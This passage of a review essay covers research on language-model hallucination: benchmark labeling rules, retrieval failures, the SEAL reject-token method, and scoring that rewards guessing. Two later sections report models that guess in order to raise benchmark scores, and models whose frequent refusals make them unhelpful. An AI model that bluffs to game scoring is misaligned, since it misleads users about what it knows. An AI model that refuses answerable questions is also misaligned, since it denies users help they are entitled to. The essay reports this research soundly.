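In October 2026, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues tested the survey's main division, between factuality and faithfulness, more directly. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, they examined how researchers decide which answers to call hallucinations. Researchers usually have a model answer a set of questions, then use a program to compare its answers with short reference answers.

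An answer can be compared with a reference under either of two rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination if any claim contradicts the reference or is a specific detail that is false. Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the reference is "Blue". The answer "green" is a hallucination under both rules. "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule, because it adds a detail that the reference does not contain.

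Valjakka and colleagues had a person use the factual rule to label 900 answers from three small models, each responding to the same 300 questions. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them. Seven language models then judged all 900 answers under differently worded instructions.

Under the faithfulness wording, the judges wrongly flagged far too many answers as hallucinated. The worst case was GPT-5.4 judging 300 answers from Mistral 7B. It flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the human annotator had found free of hallucination, compared with 40 under the factual wording. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed much less between the two wordings, apparently because it had applied the faithfulness wording more leniently, so a judge's ability does not determine which rule it will apply. The smallest judges were erratic, and Llama 3 8B agreed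 with the human labels less under the factual wording for two of the three sets of answers.

Two further checks suggest that the rule is the cause. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, giving the faithfulness instruction the more detailed structure of the factual one did not detectably improve the judgments, and condensing the factual instruction did not worsen them. When the researchers removed the elaborations from answers and had the answers judged again under the faithfulness rule, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. True elaborations therefore account for more than half, but not all, of the false alarms in that test.

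These false alarms count as errors only because the target was factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is still the right target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents, where a reader may want nothing beyond the source.

The study supports keeping the survey's categories of factuality and faithfulness separate. The same answers receive very different labels under the two rules, and a benchmark that confuses them can label nearly every correct answer a hallucination. The survey's definition of faithfulness does not lead to this mistake, because the models in these tests never saw the reference answers and so could not have been unfaithful to them. Researchers took a rule that makes sense for summaries of an article and applied it to questions that came with no article. Using one word for both kinds of failure probably made this easier, and later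 readers cannot detect the mistake from a yes-or-no label of "hallucination".

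## Experiments on retrieval and the limits of knowledge

Retrieval-augmented generation reduces hallucination by letting a model look up facts it lacks, but does not end it. Huang's group devoted a chapter of the survey's 2024 version to the reasons. They left open the related problem of whether a model can detect the limits of its knowledge. Both problems arise when a search does not return the answer and the model must determine whether to say so.

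### The survey's account of retrieval

The survey calls faults in the search "retrieval failure" and faults in the answer that the model writes from the results "generation bottleneck".

A search can fail because of the question. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks for the record for the fastest mile run on a track. The search returns an article about motor racing, and the model awards the record to a sports car, at 32 seconds. In another, a user asks which university the discoverer of penicillin graduated from. The search finds a passage on Alexander Fleming's discovery that doesn't mention his education, and the model answers Oxford. (Fleming trained in London.)

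The sources can also be wrong or out of date. Language models write a growing share of the web, and Huang's group cite evidence that retrievers, the programs that search for sources, tend to favour such text over human writing. Retrievers also make mistakes. They split documents into chunks and compare a numerical summary of each with the question, so a bad split can separate a sentence from the context that explains it.

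The model can then mishandle what the search returns. Irrelevant passages may mislead it, and it may miss a fact in the middle of a long input or fail to tie its claims to their sources. A document may also contradict the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The survey cites experiments with conflicting results on which of the two the model follows. Earlier, smaller models tended to rely on this stored knowledge, while larger ones readily followed coherent but false passages.

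The survey's two headings can overlap. In another example, a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. The system retrieves a passage about high altitudes, where water boils at lower temperatures, "such as 95°C at elevations above 2,000 meters", and the model gives 95°C as the answer. Huang's group class this as a needless search, because the model should have been able to answer without retrieval. But the passage also states that water boils at a higher temperature at sea level, which was good reason to reject 95°C, so the error belongs at least as much to the second stage.

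### Tests of the two stages

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated the two stages experimentally. They do not cite the survey, so their work is independent evidence about its diagnosis. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. The passage on high altitudes would be insufficient because it does not give the figure for sea level.

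The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a language model can apply it without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it correctly in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases that people had labelled. Joren and colleagues then gave 1,452 questions from three datasets, with retrieved or supplied passages, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B. Another automatic judge marked each reply as a correct answer, a hallucination or an abstention.

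Their results support both parts of the survey's diagnosis. In Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context. That counts as a failure of retrieval, even though Musique supplies its own passages. But the models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, usually more often than they abstained, and better retrieval can't fix those errors. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because the document and the answer key disagreed, but in other cases the model had the facts and failed to combine them.

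The leading models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or it combined one missing fact from the passage with what it had learned. Making the models abstain whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

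Retrieval also made the models less likely to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident. The table alone does not establish this, since a model should abstain less when the context contains the answer. The better evidence is that all four models often hallucinated on questions with insufficient context, where abstaining would have been safer. This adds to the survey, whose retrieval chapter has little on abstention beyond a method that lets a model reply "unknown".

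They also tried combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer is right, and withholding the answer if the combined score was too low. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, this raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions they still answered. The gain was uneven, and the sufficiency label did not help Gemma on Musique. Training models on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

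Vendors of commercial legal research tools advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate or avoid hallucinations, and one promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested these claims in a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers committed to their methods in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 used as a general-purpose chatbot.

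This supports the survey's general warning about retrieval, but one cannot tell from an error rate alone how many of the errors came from the search and how many from the model. Poor sources are probably not the main explanation, since these companies maintain professional legal databases. Both studies date from 2024 and tested models that their developers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products. But in Kim and colleagues' tests of October 2026, methods that supplied outside knowledge still left about four-fifths of detected confabulations uncorrected.

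### What a model cannot know

The survey closes with two directions for research, vision-language models (which take images as input) and the knowledge boundary. Huang's group give an example of each of the three kinds of missing knowledge that they count among the causes of hallucination:

- Rare knowledge. A model attributes phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, to a mutation in the haemoglobin gene, when the gene at fault is called PAH.
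- Recent knowledge. Asked who will be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, a model names Michelle Obama.
- Copyrighted knowledge. Asked how a novel published last year ends, a model makes up an ending.

The third kind is the least well supported. The novel in the example is also recent, which alone could explain why the model didn't know it. The survey assumes that developers train only on text they may legally use, but authors have sued several developers for training on copyrighted books.

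A model that could detect these gaps could abstain, and some evidence suggests that it contains the information it would need. As a model processes a sentence, it produces many numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the sentence is true. The survey cites several studies that used probes to find patterns related to truth, and another which found that models internally encode that a question has no answer even when they go on to answer it. It also cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that two well-known kinds of probe did not generalise adequately. Huang's group therefore left open whether anyone can reliably read a model's beliefs.

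Kim and colleagues found that a model's internal states revealed confabulations better than its wording did. This is somewhat encouraging, although a signal can predict errors without being a belief. That distinction may not matter for a practical warning system, provided the signal still works on questions unlike those used to develop it.

### Training a model to reject its guesses

Six of the survey's eleven authors also co-wrote *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites the survey for the meaning of hallucination and for the claim that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it can teach it to hallucinate. Its method, SEAL, changes what the model learns from examples that contain new facts.

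In ordinary fine-tuning, the training target is always the next word of the example answer. SEAL adds a reject token, an extra item in the vocabulary that stands for "I lack the knowledge to continue". When the model's favourite next word differs from the correct one, part of the target moves to this token. The share that moves is

0.5 × (1 − probability of the correct word ÷ probability of the favourite word).

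Suppose the question is who first walked on the Moon, and the model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.1 and "Yuri" 0.4. The share assigned to rejection is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4), or 0.375, so training pushes the model 62.5% towards "Neil" and 37.5% towards rejection. If "Neil" were already the most probable word, the share would be zero. A further penalty discourages the model from rejecting words it can predict correctly.

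When the trained model answers questions, the system keeps eight candidate continuations and lowers the scores of those with a high probability of rejection. It never outputs the rejection token.

Huang and colleagues tested SEAL on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and six sets of factual questions. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SEAL |
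| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 67.03 | 64.09 | 66.52 |
| Natural Questions | 37.31 | 35.68 | 39.50 |
| PopQA | 33.17 | 32.30 | 38.95 |
| SimpleQA | 9.22 | 8.71 | 9.48 |
| Biographies (factual score) | 33.05 | 24.95 | 29.75 |
| LongFact (F1) | 68.87 | 64.52 | 67.21 |

Averaged over the three models, SEAL improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 8.59% on short answers and 10.80% on long ones. These are relative gains, so a rise from 35.68 to 39.50 counts as 10.7%. But the original models, before any fine-tuning, scored higher than their SEAL versions in 13 of 18 comparisons, including all six for the largest model. SEAL therefore mostly limits the damage that fine-tuning does. That is still useful, because developers fine-tune models to make them follow instructions, and SEAL did not weaken that ability in the tests.

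The reject token also gives some information about the knowledge boundary. The researchers tested 500 questions, half of which Llama-3-8B could answer. The token's probability was below 0.1 for 75.2% of the known questions, and it was among the three most likely next tokens for 77.8% of the unknown ones. The two groups clearly differ, but the figures are based on different cut-offs, so they can't be combined into a single error rate.

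In a separate test, Huang and colleagues let the model choose the reject token and replaced its answer with a refusal when it did. Asked who wrote the lyrics to "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Brother", the ordinary model named Bob Dylan, while the SEAL model said it was not sure. The dataset's answer, Bobby Scott, is also wrong, since he wrote the music and Bob Russell wrote the words. Moving more of the training target to the reject token made the model refuse more of the questions it couldn't answer, but it also gave fewer correct answers to those it could.

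The main table does not measure this ability. It scores the short questions by correct answers, so the model would have gained nothing by declining to answer.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this way of scoring is a large part of the problem. They cite the older survey by Ji and colleagues but not the one by Huang's group. Their paper is relevant to the question that Huang's group left open, but it is not an example of their survey's influence.

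The first part of their argument concerns the long initial phase of training on text. They compare producing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Suppose that someone uses a model's probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and erroneous statements. In simplified form, their result is

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ.

V/E is the number of valid responses to a question divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training text. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it can sort valid dates from erroneous ones no better than chance, with an error rate of one half. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so V/E is 1/364. If δ is also small, nearly every date the model gives will be wrong.

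This gives a minimum error rate for the survey's category of rare knowledge. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then δ would be large because those answers would not match the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and they ask why it so often fails to do so.

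Their answer is that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. For example, suppose two models each know 60 of the answers on a 100-question test and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60, while the one that guesses gets about 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70.

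Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point and the guessing model's score drops to 40. At 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and its score drops to −20. The abstaining model scores 60 regardless of the penalty.

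Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Even with retrieval, a system can gain by guessing when its search fails. This may help explain why the models in the retrieval experiment answered so often from insufficient documents, although Joren and colleagues did not test this explanation.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, gives SimpleQA figures that show how accuracy can mislead. The last two rows follow from the first three.

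| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Mathematically, guessing raises a model's expected score under this kind of scoring, but that does not establish how much of the hallucination in real models comes from developers' pursuit of high scores. The 2025 paper reports no experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules. The table also includes a mild counterexample, which shows that developers can resist the incentive to guess. OpenAI built a model that abstained on half the questions while the leaderboards still rewarded accuracy.

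*Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026. Kalai and his co-authors use the term "open rubric" evaluations for tests that state their penalties. They suggest making open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks because tests designed specifically for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

### How often models answer when they should abstain

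The last row of that table comes closest to measuring how often a model answers wrongly when it should abstain, but many published rates use a different denominator. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI policy, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how the rate was defined, since gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on a single test can be 26%, 33% or 54% depending on the definition.

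Questions about things that do not exist avoid this difficulty, because a model should never answer as if those things were real. HalluLens used this approach with invented animals and bookshops, and *PhantomBench* (2026) extends it. The six main models it tested hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented thing existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Models can often recognise an invention when asked directly whether it exists, but fail to use that knowledge when the question assumes it does. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. These are mostly small open models, and those that abstained more on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

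*KGHaluBench* (2026) measures how much such caution reduces models' usefulness on questions about real things. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of its questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.67%, a difference due almost entirely to Llama abstaining more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which makes them safer but often unhelpful.

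Refusals can reverse a ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tests whether models writing code call for software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. Among five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of packages mentioned, at 5.02%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.63%, close to the 3.59% that an earlier study reported for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024 on this measure. But as a share of all responses, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. If the refusals contained no invented packages, its rate among the prompts it answered was about 3.1%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.39% of all responses, the highest of the five.
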